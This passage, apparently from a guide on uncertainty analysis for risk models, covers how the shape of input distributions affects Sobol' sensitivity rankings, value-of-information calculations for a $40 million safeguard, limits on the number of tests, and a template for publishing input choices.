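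The effect of a distribution's shape also depends on how the model responds to the input. Lessmann, Beyer and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of Distributional Shape of Substance Parameters on Exposure Model Output*, compared uniform, triangular and lognormal inputs in a model of eight chemicals in the environment. Shape affected the variance of the output about ten times as much as its mean, and had no influence where the response was perfectly linear. In a linear model, the means and variances of independent inputs determine the mean and variance of the output, though its extreme percentiles can still change with the shape. Shape can also make little difference to central estimates from a large survey, as in Adamczewski's reanalysis of AI timeline forecasts.

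### Whether the ranking of inputs is reliable

Analysts often use a sensitivity analysis to decide which inputs to study further, but how it ranks the inputs can depend on the chosen distributions. The ranking didn't change in Hamed and Bedient's study, but it did when Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, tested a model of rice growth. They generated many plausible input distributions by varying which published values they used, and calculated Sobol' indices for each. The two most important inputs swapped places in 22% of cases.

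*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) proposes treating an input as reliably the most important only if its lowest index across all plausible distributions is higher than the highest index of every other input. If one input's index ranges from 35% to 60% and another's from 20% to 40%, the ranking is uncertain.

Borgonovo and colleagues describe two ways to handle several plausible sets of distributions. The analyst can test each set separately and stop if the rankings agree. If they disagree, the analyst can mix the sets using weights, but a mixture can make inputs dependent even if they are independent within every set. This happens in SaferAI's models, where each run uses a single expert's answers.

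When the model is slow to run, the analyst can reuse old runs to test a new distribution. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, recalculate Sobol' indices by weighting each stored run by how much more or less likely its input values are under the new distribution. They also search for the small changes in the distributions that would alter an index most. Reweighting can't test values outside the original range, so the original runs should cover a wide range.

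### Deciding whether to collect more evidence

More evidence about an input is worth paying for if it could change the decision and its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million for one year and would prevent the whole loss. On current evidence, the mean loss is $26 million, so the safeguard isn't worth buying.

The analyst can calculate the most that a study of harm per success could be worth:

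1. The expected number of successes is about 6.25, so the expected loss for a known harm h is 6.25h.
2. The safeguard is worth buying if 6.25h exceeds $40 million, which means that h exceeds $6.4 million. The lognormal gives this an 11% chance.
3. In those cases, buying the safeguard saves 6.25h − $40 million. In all others, the decision stays the same and the study saves nothing.
4. Averaging these savings over the distribution of h gives about $17 million.

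The same calculation for the number of attempts gives $3.5 million. These figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes a study would reveal the exact value. A $5 million study could therefore be worthwhile if it measured harm, but not if it measured the number of attempts.

The value of evidence also depends on the distribution family. If harm is log-uniform, learning its exact value is worth only about $6 million. The analyst should repeat the calculation for each family consistent with the evidence.

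Collecting data to identify the right distribution family is often impractical. Haas found that reliably distinguishing between the families takes more than 200 samples when the standard deviation exceeds the mean. For a new type of attack, asking experts about the tail is easier.

### Keeping the number of tests manageable

Ferson and colleagues object that sensitivity studies are cumbersome, computationally demanding and hard to interpret, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Ten inputs with three possible distribution families each give 59,049 combinations, even if the endpoints stay fixed. Ferson and colleagues propose calculating with probability boxes instead.

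The objection is right that no analyst can try everything, but most combinations have no bearing on the decision. A model with ten inputs might need about 30 runs:

- Move each input's upper and lower endpoints separately, which takes 20 runs.
- For the two inputs that bring the result closest to changing the decision, try three families each in every combination, which takes nine runs.
- Move all the doubtful inputs together in the direction that would change the decision, which takes one run.

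The analyst should choose which outputs to examine before running the tests, because the chance of crossing a distant threshold can be sensitive to a range's width even when the chance of crossing a nearby one isn't. The recalculated odds of AI acceleration are an example. Listing the alternative distributions in advance also helps, because then nobody can select only those that support a preferred answer.

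If a plausible alternative distribution changes the decision, the analyst can stop testing and try to settle which distribution to use. If none does, the conclusion holds only for the alternatives tested.

### What to publish

For each important input, the analyst should publish the endpoint record described earlier, along with the reason for the family, the alternatives and the output under each one. EPA's policy directs probabilistic methods towards the factors that sensitivity analyses identify as important, so inputs with little influence need only a brief entry. An entry for harm per success might look like this:

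| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Average harm per successful attack, in dollars; epistemic uncertainty |
| Lower endpoint | $17,000, 5th percentile; insurance claims from small firms |
| Upper endpoint | $15 million, 95th percentile; expert judgement, with no data on larger losses |
| Family | Lognormal, because harm is a product of several uncertain factors |
| Alternatives | Log-uniform and log-logistic, with the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |
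| Mean yearly loss | Lognormal $26 million; log-uniform $18 million; log-logistic infinite |
| Chance of losing over $1 billion | Lognormal 0.31%; log-uniform 0.02%; log-logistic 0.64% |
| Effect on the decision | A $40 million safeguard is not worth buying with the first two; the third needs an upper limit on harm |
| Evidence that would change the choice | A credible account of how average harm could exceed $15 million |

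The report should also state which inputs the analyst changed together, how the model handles dependence between inputs, and which plausible alternatives remain untested. Publishing the code lets reviewers test those alternatives themselves.
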